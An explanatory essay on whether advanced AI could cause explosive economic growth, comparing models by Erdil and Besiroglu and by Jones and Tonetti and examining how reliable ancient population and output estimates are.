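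The English example is weaker than it looks because England wanted to keep its machines for itself, not to use them less. A government that requires a human doctor or judge to approve every decision doesn't have to stop foreign smugglers, and such rules could keep people doing many tasks for decades. But to prevent explosive growth worldwide, most large economies would have to keep these rules even as growth elsewhere made the rules more and more expensive.

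Energy and land leave room for a boom, but perhaps a short one. Trammell and Korinek note that sunlight delivers energy to the earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If land use has to grow in line with output, the economy can grow nearly seventyfold before it runs out of habitable land, which would take 16 years at 30 per cent a year. Using land more efficiently would extend that period.

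Resources can also slow growth before they run out. Natural resources receive less than 5 per cent of income today. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if technology improves at a constant rate and everything except resources can be accumulated, output grows 20 times as fast as technology. If technology improved by 1 per cent a year, output would grow by 20 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent if only capital could be accumulated. Growth would pass 30 per cent only if technology also improved faster.

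Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate the risk of a bottleneck that nobody has thought of. Growth rates have risen about thirtyfold since farming began, and in that time one major bottleneck appeared, when population stopped responding to output. A simple statistical rule gives a 40 per cent chance of a second bottleneck before growth speeds up another tenfold. They think the true risk is much smaller, because a $\beta$ of 0.68 leaves a wide margin.

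Building power stations and chip factories takes time as well. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China has sustained growth of around 10 per cent a year and peaked at about 15 per cent, so reaching 30 per cent requires only doubling that peak, and AI could help with the construction. They also claim that investment delays of a few years would reduce growth only slightly, but their own equation gives a larger effect. If growth would be 30 per cent without delays, an average delay of one year reduces it to 24 per cent, two years to 21 per cent and five years to 16 per cent. Such delays would keep growth below the explosive threshold unless the feedback were considerably stronger.

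If AI that can do most or all human work arrives this century, Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth by the century's end about as likely as not, which they define as a probability between 33 and 66 per cent. They report that Davidson tentatively put the chance at 30 per cent. If the nine objections in the table were independent, the chance that none of them prevented explosive growth would be between 9 and 57 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu's higher range depends on the objections overlapping. For example, very capable AI could help people get round several bottlenecks at once, while a low elasticity between tasks would strengthen several objections.

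## The case that growth stays near 2 per cent or speeds up slowly

Charles Jones of Stanford University starts from the fact that Americans have been automating work for 150 years and growth has not sped up. On his chart, American income per person has stayed close to a line rising 2 per cent a year since 1870, except during the Depression of the 1930s and the rebound during and after the Second World War. In an essay quoted by Conversable Economist, Jones lists inventions from those years, including the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors and the internet. Many such inventions also automated parts of research, yet apparently none changed the long-run growth rate.

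New technologies may not change the growth rate, even when they transform daily life. AI would then make people richer at about the usual pace. In the slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones also suggests that growth might have slowed without these inventions, and that each one helped keep it at 2 per cent. If so, AI could be the latest invention to keep growth going for a while longer. He calls this view pessimistic but possible.

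Both readings predict about 2 per cent growth if AI matters roughly as much as electricity did, but they differ if it matters more. If the economy needed a stream of great inventions just to grow at 2 per cent, nothing keeps growth at that rate, and an unusually large invention could raise it. This reading also requires some luck, because the inventions would have had to offset a slowdown almost exactly for 150 years. Philippon's linear growth requires similar luck.

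### A chart that begins after the Industrial Revolution

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expects growth to stay near 2 per cent even as AI advances. His October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has a chapter called "AGI will blend into 2% GDP growth". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Karpathy thinks AGI is about a decade away, so his forecast doesn't depend on AI progress stopping.

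Patel objects that the Industrial Revolution changed the growth rate itself, so there is a precedent for another change. Jones's chart can't be used to rebut this objection because it starts in 1870, after that change. The chart is good evidence that several large inventions since then left growth roughly where it was, but it covers only one period of steady growth, so it can't show how such a period ends.

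The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, considers Karpathy's position indefensible, partly because he thinks it denies the premise of AGI. He has a point, because the inventions on Jones's list took over particular tasks, whereas the models of explosive growth assume machines that can do most or all tasks.

Matt Clancy, an economist who debates explosive growth in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, takes the precedents more seriously than Karpathy does. He grants that growth could speed up again, since it has before and has sometimes reached double digits in countries that were catching up. But he points out that economists don't usually attribute any of those episodes to a sudden influx of intelligence. The episodes show that growth can change pace, but they are only indirect evidence about AI.

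### How weak links limit the gains

A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls such remaining tasks weak links. The idea comes from another of Kremer's models, named after the O-rings, or rubber seals, of the space shuttle Challenger. In 1986 cold weather made the seals brittle, and their failure destroyed the shuttle, however good its other parts were.

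Weak links can also explain why automation doesn't always put people out of work. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones notes that there are more radiologists now, and they earn more, because they do more than read scans. He thinks automating three quarters of a job's tasks can raise wages, while automating all of them lowers wages.

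Most of the economy is more forgiving than a space shuttle. People can partly make up for a shortage of one thing with more of another, and the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ measures how easily. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what happens to output if some tasks become free and unlimited. In simplified form, output $Y$ depends on those tasks, $X$, and on all the rest, $R$:

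$$Y^{-k}=aX^{-k}+bR^{-k}\qquad\text{with}\qquad k=\frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}$$

When $\sigma$ is below 1, $k$ is positive. In a competitive market, the first term's fraction of the total equals $s$, the share of spending that goes to the tasks in $X$. If $X$ becomes infinite, $X^{-k}$ falls to zero and only the fraction $1-s$ of the total remains. Output is then multiplied by

$$(1-s)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

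The table shows how much output rises.

| Tasks that become free | $\sigma=0.2$ | $\sigma=0.3$ | $\sigma=0.5$ | $\sigma=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| A third of GDP | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Half of GDP | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

The second row is Jones and Tonetti's example of automating all cognitive work. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they assume half of this pays for work a person could do remotely on a computer. They give the gain at $\sigma=0.3$ as 18 per cent, but the formula gives 19. If $\sigma$ were 1, the gain would be infinite even for software, because enough software could then replace anything else.

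The formula assumes that nothing else changes, so the people who used to do the automated tasks stay idle. If they instead move to the jobs still left to people and do them equally well, twice as many people do those jobs, and at $\sigma=0.3$ the gain from automating cognitive work rises from 19 to 48 per cent. More investment would raise it further. Erdil and Besiroglu let workers move in this way, which is one reason their formula for a temporary surge gives much larger increases.

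### Which elasticity to use

Jones uses different values of $\sigma$ in different works. According to Conversable Economist, his published essay has GDP rising by 19 per cent if AI replaces all cognitive labour, which he assumes is half of all inputs. That implies a $\sigma$ of 0.2. But in his slides from May 2026, he says infinite software would make people 2 per cent richer, which requires a $\sigma$ of 0.5. A $\sigma$ of 0.2 would make them only half a per cent richer. Jones and Tonetti's March version uses 0.3.

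An earlier figure was much higher. *The Compounding Fail*, a blog post about Jones's essay, reports that automating cognitive labour might raise GDP by roughly 50 per cent over a decade. The formula gives exactly 50 per cent if that labour accounts for a third of GDP and $\sigma$ is 0.5. If Jones calculated the earlier figure that way, the lower one comes from a different assumption about $\sigma$, not from new evidence about AI.

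Jones and Tonetti defend a low value of $\sigma$ with studies of how easily capital replaces labour. One review argues for an average elasticity of 0.3, and two more recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on $\sigma$ because firms also automate new tasks when wages rise, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks are. This supports a value below about 0.7, but that is a wide range, and the table shows how much depends on where $\sigma$ falls within it.

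They also point to the share of business income that pays for computers and other information technology. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 per cent, even though computers are now used almost everywhere. Falling prices outweighed growing use, as one would expect if $\sigma$ is below 1.

The chart is weaker evidence for a $\sigma$ as low as 0.3. At that value, halving the price of computing relative to other prices would cut computing's share of income by 38 per cent if computers kept doing the same tasks. The relative price has halved many times since 2000, yet the share has fallen by only about 30 per cent. Either computers took over many new tasks, as Jones and Tonetti believe, or $\sigma$ is much closer to 1.

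### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use the same framework to explain past growth. People or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. TFP growth then has two parts:

$$\text{TFP growth}=\text{baseline}+\text{capital's share of income}\times\text{machines' lead}$$

The baseline is how fast people get better at their tasks, plus any general improvement, such as better products. The machines' lead is how much faster machines get better at their tasks than people do at theirs. TFP in American private business grew by 1.2 per cent a year from 1950 to 2023. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the baseline was at most −0.1 per cent a year and the lead at least 3.6 percentage points. Weighted by the capital share of 0.35, the lead accounts for all the growth.

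To get these numbers, they first estimate how quickly machines took over people's tasks. About a third of tasks were automated in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, so people lost roughly 1.7 per cent of their remaining tasks each year. Concentrating the same workers on fewer tasks raises output per worker, by $1.7/(1-0.3)$ or about 2.4 per cent a year at $\sigma=0.3$. But their measure of labour's productivity grew by only 2.3 per cent a year, so none of that growth can be attributed to people getting better at their tasks.

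This is less surprising than it seems, because the official figures already take out the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti think that a graduate today, without a computer, would probably not be much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than a graduate in 1950.

The estimates also assume that firms tend to automate tasks with above-average labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti base this on the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that what people find hard is often easy for machines. People find walking and seeing easier than chess because those abilities evolved over millions of years.

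The automation figures are less certain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. In their January 2026 draft, they call this the "weak link" in their results and warn that the numbers are likely to change. If automation was half as fast as estimated, the baseline could be as high as 1.1 per cent a year and the machines' lead as low as 0.1 percentage points. Almost all growth could then have come from better workers and general improvements. The conclusion that machines drove American growth therefore depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates.

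How much growth is attributed to automation also depends on what is counted. Switching a task from a worker to a machine adds nothing at first, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes as the machine keeps improving. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had improved as they did, at least 87 per cent of later TFP growth would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at a fixed set of tasks, and those tasks would have become so cheap that improving them further hardly mattered. Balsinde (2026) gives another estimate, around half, in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti in February.

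### Three futures that look the same until about 2100

Jones and Tonetti add research to the model for their forecasts. A 1 per cent increase in ideas makes machines about 4 per cent better but people only 0.5 per cent better. Firms then automate more tasks, including research tasks. The models of explosive growth have the same feedback loop, but here weak links slow it.

If automation continues as it has since 1950, growth speeds up slowly. The table shows how far output per person exceeds what it would have been at a constant growth rate. The May figures come from Jones's slides.

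| Version in 2026 | By 2040 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4% | 19% |
| March | 3% | 13% |
| May | 4% | 15% |

In the May version, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to about 3 per cent by around 2080, when output per person is 38 per cent above trend. A person living through this would hardly notice the acceleration. The change from 19 to 13 per cent between January and March is small compared with the uncertainty in the automation estimates, but it confirms the warning about the numbers was justified.

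What happens later depends on the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities.

| Tasks left to people in the long run | Growth | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| None | Explosive | Rises to 100% |
| 3% | Falls to about 0.5% a year | Falls to zero |
| Ever fewer, but never none | Keeps rising for a long time | Stays a little above a third |

If machines eventually do everything, income becomes infinite in about two centuries, according to Balsinde. If people always have to do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Income follows almost the same path in both cases for the next 75 years, so growth figures from the coming decades couldn't show which future the economy is heading for. Jones and Tonetti suggest some tasks that might keep limiting growth: helping a patient with dementia through a confused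 night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. They claim only that people may do such tasks for several decades.

The middle case, with ever fewer human tasks, is very sensitive to the assumptions. Its long-run growth rate is

$$g=\frac{\Phi n}{1-\Phi}$$

where $n$ is population growth and $\Phi$ is the strength of the feedback. If $\Phi$ is 1 or more and the population is growing, growth explodes. In the March version, $\Phi$ is 0.95 and the population grows by 1 per cent a year, so output eventually grows by 19 per cent a year, though the economy takes a very long time to get there. In the January draft $\Phi$ was above 1.

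Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation for $\Phi$ based on recent data:

$$\Phi\approx\frac{0.5+\dfrac{x}{1-\sigma}}{3}$$

The 0.5 is how fast people improve, $x$ is the percentage of their remaining tasks that machines take over each year, and 3 is the growth rate of output. With an $x$ of 1.7 and a $\sigma$ of 0.3, $\Phi$ is just below 1. A $\sigma$ of 0.2 gives a $\Phi$ of about 0.88 and long-run growth of 7 per cent. A $\sigma$ of 0.5 gives a $\Phi$ of 1.3, and growth eventually explodes. Even without assuming that AI speeds up automation, the values of $\sigma$ in Jones's work lead to very different long-run growth. The results differ much less over the next few decades, because the feedback takes so long to build up.

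### If every machine improved like a computer

Jones and Tonetti also simulate a sharp break with the past, which Jones calls "Moore's Law everywhere" after the long-running exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. In this scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the American computer industry, where their lead was 9.5 points a year instead of 3.6.

In the May version, growth in this case starts at 4.7 per cent, passes 7 per cent in 2030 and reaches 13 per cent in 2040. Income in 2040 is 3.2 times what it would have been on the old trend. In the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti regard this case and the continuation of past trends as extremes, and expect something in between.

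The simulation starts in about 2020. Since then American growth has reached 5 to 7 per cent only in 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic. The simulation's dates therefore make sense only as years counted from a break that would have to come later. Growth would reach 13 per cent about 20 years after that break.

That is slow compared with the calculation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in which output becomes infinite six years after software research is fully automated, but it would still be the largest economic change in American history. In this model, weak links delay an explosion and prevent it only if some human tasks remain essential for ever.

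### Forecasts for a single decade

Economists had made modest forecasts before Jones and Tonetti. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American TFP growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 points. Over ten years, AI would add less than 1 per cent to productivity by Acemoglu's estimate and about 7 per cent by Aghion and Bunel's.

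Both estimates predate today's AI systems, so they are more useful for showing how widely careful economists could differ than as current forecasts. If capital receives about 42 per cent of income, as it did in 2023, Jones and Tonetti's equation implies that the machines' lead would have to widen by about 0.2 points a year to produce Acemoglu's figure and 1.7 points to produce Aghion and Bunel's. Matching the computer industry would widen it by almost 6 points a year.

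The newer work falls within or slightly above the earlier range. A gain of 4 per cent over the 20 years to 2040 adds 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. If automating all cognitive work raised GDP by 19 per cent over two decades, it would add about 0.9 points a year. With that increase, American income per person would grow by nearly 3 per cent a year, well above its historical trend but about a tenth of Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

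Early evidence on how people use AI also pointed to small gains. Equitable Growth's *What impact is artificial intelligence having on the U.S. labor market* describes research finding that Americans adopted generative AI faster than they had adopted the personal computer. Almost 40 per cent had used it in the previous week, and 23 per cent of workers had used it for work, but it saved only 1.4 per cent of working hours. Using all of that time to produce more would raise output once, by about 1 per cent. Savings can grow as the systems improve, so this figure measures only what AI had achieved at the time.

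### Will automation stay this slow?

Past technologies give good reason to expect delays. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) quotes the economic historian Paul David, who described factory electrification as "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". Jones gives the more recent example of self-driving cars, which completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, more than 20 years ago, in 2005.

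Jones and Tonetti's critics object mainly to assuming that this pace will continue. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, praises their account of past automation but finds little in the model that is specific to AI. In the model, all research adds to one general stock of ideas, so companies can't aim it at the tasks that hold output back, though they would have strong reasons to. Jones himself argues that these weak links earn high returns because they are scarce, so whoever automates one can expect a large profit.

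Coey also doubts that past estimates still apply to research. The model assumes that ideas get harder to find at the rate economists have measured among human researchers, but AI may be better at combining existing ideas and choosing promising experiments. The model also doesn't separate AI research from other research, so AI can't improve itself any faster than it improves other technologies. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues do model chips and software separately, but their thresholds for explosive growth assume a $\sigma$ of 1, so each model leaves out much of what drives the other's results.

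Adding "digital workers" to the model, as Coey suggests, would change less than it seems to, because Jones and Tonetti already let companies build as many machines as they can pay for, and a machine can fully replace a person in any automated task. A digital worker that could take on hundreds of new tasks at once would matter, though, because it would speed up automation itself. Coey also points out that people and AI often do a task together. If AI makes people better at the bottleneck tasks, human productivity could grow faster than the 0.5 per cent a year that Jones and Tonetti assume. He admits that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

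Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. He argues that AI became a different kind of technology about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect. He predicts that by about 2030 AI and robots will do better than people at every task that economic growth requires. Some weak links will remain, such as energy, but most won't be human labour, so a low $\sigma$ between human and automated tasks will no longer matter.

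McCluskey attributes Jones's slow growth almost entirely to the low elasticity. But Jones and Tonetti use the same elasticity in their slow and fast cases, and growth in 2040 differs by more than 10 percentage points between the two. How fast machines improve matters at least as much as the elasticity.

He also says that Jones's model should produce his forecast if it uses his assumptions. A rough calculation suggests that this is possible, but only if machines also improve very quickly. Suppose machines can do everything from 2030, people save 20 per cent of output, and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year. If capital initially produces 0.4 times its own value a year, as in Jones and Tonetti's starting figures, investment alone makes the economy grow by 3 per cent a year, and improvements in the machines add to that. If they improve by 10 per cent a year, as in the computer industry,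 growth starts at 13 per cent and reaches 30 per cent in about 2041. If they improve by 4 per cent, as in business as a whole, growth starts at 7 per cent and doesn't reach 30 per cent until the 2060s. Faster research would bring both dates forward.

McCluskey's forecast therefore needs two things to happen at about the same time. Robots have to become general enough to replace people by around 2030, and the whole stock of machines then has to improve about as fast as computers have. He is confident about the first because he thinks software is no longer the main obstacle and the remaining work is mostly ordinary hardware engineering. Jones's example of self-driving cars is a reason for doubt, since their developers also had working prototypes long before they had a large business.

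## How far estimates from before 1800 can decide between the views

Philippon and Jones argue from the records of the last few centuries, and Davidson's case for automation doesn't depend on ancient figures. But we need those figures to choose between Hanson's separate regimes and Roodman's continuous acceleration. In Hanson's account, the growth rate stayed roughly constant through thousands of years of farming, while in Roodman's it rose throughout. If growth responds to size as strongly as Roodman estimates, an economy that becomes forty times as large should end up growing nearly eight times as fast, which accurate figures would easily show.

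### Output figures without output records

Ancient output figures, like Roodman's total for 10,000 BCE, are estimates of population multiplied by estimates of income per person. The table lists Roodman's sources for both estimates.

| Date | Population | Income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | An atlas from 1978 | Assumed to be $400 |
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | The same atlas | Interpolated |
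| 1, 1000 and 1500 | The same atlas | Maddison's estimates |
| Other dates before 1500 | The same atlas | Interpolated |
| 1820 onwards | Increasingly censuses | Maddison's estimates, at closer intervals |

To interpolate income, Roodman assumes that it rose and fell with population. He admits that this assumption can be wrong. Many historians think Europeans became richer on average after the Black Death because the survivors had more land each, but in Roodman's series, world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

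De Long instead estimated income from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and he applied this relationship to population estimates going back a million years. An error in population therefore affects his output figures twice, once directly and once through income. Roodman also objects that the relationship comes from a period when people were escaping the Malthusian limits that had held for most of history, and that De Long had to fill in some of the modern figures himself.

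By De Long's method, income rose from $404 in the year 1 to $494 in 1000. Maddison later published his own estimates, in which it fell from $467 to $453. He had no world income records for those years either, so the comparison doesn't show who was right.

There is real evidence for some places. For France, Roodman uses a series with good coverage from 1280. It draws on wages and prices from sources such as the records of work on Chartres Cathedral. But it covers only one country, and it starts more than eleven thousand years after his series for the world does.

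The latest release of Maddison's database, *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2023), covers 169 countries and the years from 1 to 2022. But according to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2025), only some of the country estimates go back to the year 1, and the regional estimates start in 1820. Anyone who wants a world total for years before 1820 still has to build one.

### A population figure chosen to fit a curve

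Between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, income per person in Roodman's series rises by about a sixth, while population rises about fortyfold, so the ancient output figures are mostly population figures. The population estimates come from the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Kremer also used the book, as did De Long, whose series Hanson (2000) adopted. Both sides of the argument therefore depend on the same source for the whole farming era.

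Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, considers McEvedy and Jones's population figures for most countries before 1500 little more than guesses. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. He and Jones were open about this, writing that there was nothing on which to base calculations for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century, but they gave figures anyway. Their estimates for Burma start in 400 BCE, but the evidence they cite is a count of houses in 1783 and censuses from 1871 onwards. In their figures, the populations of more than a third of all countries grow by the same percentage between the years 1 and 1000.

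Maddison reused many of these numbers. Guinnane calculates that Maddison revised 23 per cent of the atlas's country figures for 1000 and 40 per cent of those for 1500.

Agreement between sources is weak evidence. Roodman finds that published world totals rarely differ by more than 30 per cent, but he explains that their authors copied and adjusted one another's work. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares six population datasets, including the atlas and HYDE, a climate-modelling database that itself draws on the atlas. Independent estimates can differ much more. According to Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), serious estimates of the Roman Empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three.

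The population estimate for the year 1 matters most here. Kremer's growth rates imply that world population grew from about 4 million in 10,000 BCE to about 160 million in the year 1 and about 520 million in 1600. HYDE's compilers give an uncertainty of plus or minus 75 per cent for the year 1, but they don't say how likely the true figure is to fall within that range. The table changes only the estimate for the year 1 and keeps those for 10,000 BCE and 1600 fixed.

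| Population in the year 1 | Annual growth before | Annual growth from 1 to 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 0.023% | 0.160% |
| 160 million (Kremer) | 0.037% | 0.073% |
| 260 million | 0.042% | 0.043% |
| 280 million | 0.042% | 0.039% |

Within HYDE's range, growth either became seven times as fast or slowed down slightly. At 260 million it hardly changed.

That is 100 million more than Kremer's figure. Guinnane quotes McEvedy and Jones's reason for leaving those people out. They preferred an estimate for the year 1 that is 100 million below the agreed figure for 1000 because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they expected. If they had given both dates the same population, the acceleration in the table would have disappeared. Kremer's evidence of faster growth after the year 1 therefore depends partly on an assumption about the shape of the curve.

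Roodman's forecast holds up under large changes to the early figures. In one check, he multiplied them by a factor that shrinks from 2.7 in 10,000 BCE to almost 1 today. The same change to Kremer's population figures would remove most of the acceleration after the year 1, leaving growth of 0.035 per cent before that year and 0.044 per cent afterwards. Yet Roodman's estimate of $B$, the strength of the feedback from size to growth, rose from 0.55 to 0.62. This suggests that the estimate depends mainly on data from the last few centuries, and that the ancient figures hardly test it.

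### Garfinkel's review of the evidence

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel tests the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He is confident that growth increased in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he finds "approximately nothing" to suggest that this continued a long hyperbolic trend. He thinks a one-off transition fits the data at least as well. As far as he can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book.

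He also looked at archaeological data that he believes economists had not analysed before. Archaeologists radiocarbon-date charcoal, bones and other remains and count how many come from each period, since more remains suggest more people. In several regional series, population surges within a particular millennium, often when intensive farming is thought to have begun there, rather than growing at a steadily rising rate.

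The AI researcher Paul Christiano doesn't trust radiocarbon estimates of population for periods when people were changing how they lived, because farmers may leave more remains than hunters do, and the number of remains can then jump even if the population doesn't. He also suspects that researchers choose the starting date of "intensive farming" after seeing the surge in the data. Garfinkel can't rule this out, and he gives about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for this question. He still considers them more informative than the other datasets.

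Genetic data turned out to be a worse guide to population growth. Geneticists can estimate an "effective" population size from the diversity of living people's genes, and Garfinkel had hoped that its growth would roughly follow that of the real population. But a commenter pointed out that if a tribe with better farming wipes out its neighbours and fills their land, the total population can grow while genetic diversity, and with it the effective population, collapses. Garfinkel agreed that these datasets probably can't show how total population grew.

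He has doubts about Kremer's explanation as well as the data. From what he remembers of one economic history of China, much of the country's growth between 200 and 1800 came from new crops, reclaimed land and better-functioning markets, and much less came from new machines and methods. Roodman replies that economists count all of these as technology if they raise output from the same inputs, and that larger populations may try out more crops and institutions too. This makes the model consistent with China's history but harder to test, because almost any source of growth now counts as an idea.

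### Three noisy exponentials or one noisy hyperbola

Christiano accepts that the population figures for the years 1 to 1500 are very unreliable, and that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the figure for the year 1 could remove the apparent acceleration. This changes his view very little, because without those figures he relies on his prior judgment that continuous acceleration is more plausible than separate jumps.

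His main reason is that a hyperbola is simpler. A history made of three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry, has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He also thinks the three exponentials fit the period after 1500 terribly, because the growth rate rose over centuries instead of switching from one level to another. He argues that people take them seriously mostly because they have heard of an agricultural and an industrial revolution, and that if Garfinkel distrusts traditional guesses about population, he should also distrust this traditional division of history.

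Discarding the unreliable figures also removes evidence against the hyperbola. If the population growth rate is proportional to population, as in Kremer's model, a smooth curve through his figures for 10,000 BCE and the year 1 reaches infinity in about the year 250. With Roodman's weaker feedback, the curve reaches infinity around 1500. If the figures are taken at face value, population grew far too slowly after the year 1 to fit either curve, so people who believe in continuous acceleration have to assume large random shocks or use different figures.

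Garfinkel thinks growth before industry was probably irregular and not necessarily exponential, with some rough upper limit on its speed. A transition lasting a few centuries wouldn't have to look like one exponential replacing another, especially as new methods spread unevenly around the world. The period after 1500 is also hard to use as a test, because potatoes and maize from the Americas raised population in the Old World, which may have been a fluke rather than part of a trend. The figures are still poor, too. Garfinkel recalls that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 per cent.

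The two also disagree about what could cause a jump in growth. Christiano can see how farming might. If people gather some of their food and grow the rest, total growth picks up once farms supply a large share. Garfinkel lists seven ways industrial economies differed from earlier ones, including energy, transport, education and organised research. Christiano objects that a long list makes a jump less likely unless something changed all seven together. Garfinkel answers that they do seem to have changed within a few centuries and may have triggered one another, although he finds the usual accounts of how this happened unsatisfying.

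Roodman mostly sides with Christiano, but thinks Garfinkel is testing too narrow a claim. The growth rate doesn't have to be proportional to size (a $B$ of 1), because any $B$ above zero gives accelerating growth and a date of infinite output. Garfinkel accepts this point and Roodman's complaint about fitting curves without a theory of their errors. Roodman grants that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that those episodes may all be in the past. His favourite part of the review is the radiocarbon evidence of separate regional surges.

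The views differ less about the future than about the past. Garfinkel thinks that if growth has jumped twice, a simple extrapolation gives a better than even chance of at least one more jump, though it doesn't show when. Roodman points out that Hanson's regimes could also end in something like infinity, if each new one is much faster and arrives much sooner than the last. So even if the hyperbola is wrong, growth may not stay at 2 per cent.

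### A chart that points to its own end date

Graphs of the long record can make the data look more conclusive than they are. A well-known example is the chart in *1960*, a 2019 Slate Star Codex post by the blogger Scott Alexander, who credits most of the post's good ideas to Christiano. The chart plots how long the world economy took to double from various starting dates, with the number of years before 2020 on a logarithmic horizontal axis. The dots run down an almost straight line until about 1960 and then level off.

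Alexander writes that an ancient Egyptian, a Roman or a Victorian with the data of their own time would have predicted infinite growth in the early twenty-first century. But that date comes from the axis. When both axes are logarithmic, a straight line means

$$D=c\,(E-t)^k$$

where $D$ is the doubling time, $t$ is the year, $E$ is the year from which the chart counts back, and $c$ and $k$ are constants. If $k$ is positive, the doubling time reaches zero in year $E$, whether $E$ is 2020 or 2500. The Egyptian would have needed to know the end date before drawing the chart. When Roodman fits his model only to the data before each date, the calculation often fails for the earliest dates and doesn't settle down until around 1500.

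Alexander says his end date of 2020 is arbitrary. He needed a year late enough to avoid negative numbers, which have no logarithm. But when a reader redrew the chart with end dates of 2050 and 2100, the most recent dots moved much closer together, and a straight line could pass near them. The halt in 1960 therefore depends partly on how much space the later years take up on the axis.

The next table shows how much space different periods get. Each unit of space is a tenfold increase in the number of years before the end date.

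| End date | 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 1 to 1900 | 1900 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.77 | 1.23 | Unlimited |
| 2050 | 0.77 | 1.14 | 0.70 |
| 2100 | 0.76 | 1.02 | 0.40 |
| 2500 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.10 |

A chart of output in Roodman's paper counts back from 2050. The 120 years to 2020 take up almost as much of its axis as the ten thousand years before the year 1. If the chart counted back from 2100, those 120 years would take up about half as much. The ancient part would look nearly the same, but the recent part would be much steeper.

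Such an axis straightens a hyperbola only if it counts back from the right year. Using it therefore means assuming both the hyperbola and its end date, the two things the reader wants to check. A safer chart puts the size of the economy on the horizontal axis, which avoids choosing a date. Alexander says this gives a similar pattern.

It can't correct flaws in the data, though. The reader who changed the end date also noticed that Alexander had left out points from around the year 1 and the twelfth century, as well as all periods when output fell. Alexander concedes that his most provocative claim, that the Industrial Revolution was not a departure from trend, requires dismissing many outliers and judging heavily transformed graphs by eye.

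### What better evidence would look like

A fair test should use only data from before about 1700. Everyone agrees that growth rose afterwards, so a fit that includes the Industrial Revolution will tend to find acceleration even if there was none before it. Garfinkel says that if the hyperbolic account were right, he would expect accurate data from 5000 BCE to 1700 to give a $B$ not significantly below 0.5.

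Using population figures up to 1700, Garfinkel gets a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. This means that as a population grew fortyfold, its growth rate could have done anything from halving to rising sixfold. The range excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes constant growth, and he gives the result little weight because the figures are so bad. Roodman's model, fitted to output up to 1700, gives about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as it was in 1820. That hints at a break, but the chance would have to be below one in twenty to meet the usual threshold for statistical significance.

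Getting better fits therefore requires better proxies for output, preferably ones that aren't based on population guesses. McEvedy and Jones often estimated a country's population from what they thought its economy could support, so economists who use those estimates to measure the economy are reasoning circularly.

*An Integrative Approach to Estimating Productivity in Past Societies Using Seshat* (2021) tries to avoid that circularity by using Seshat, a databank on past societies, to estimate how much food the land could have yielded, separately from how many people lived on it. Such estimates would still measure potential rather than actual output, but they would provide a check on the atlas.

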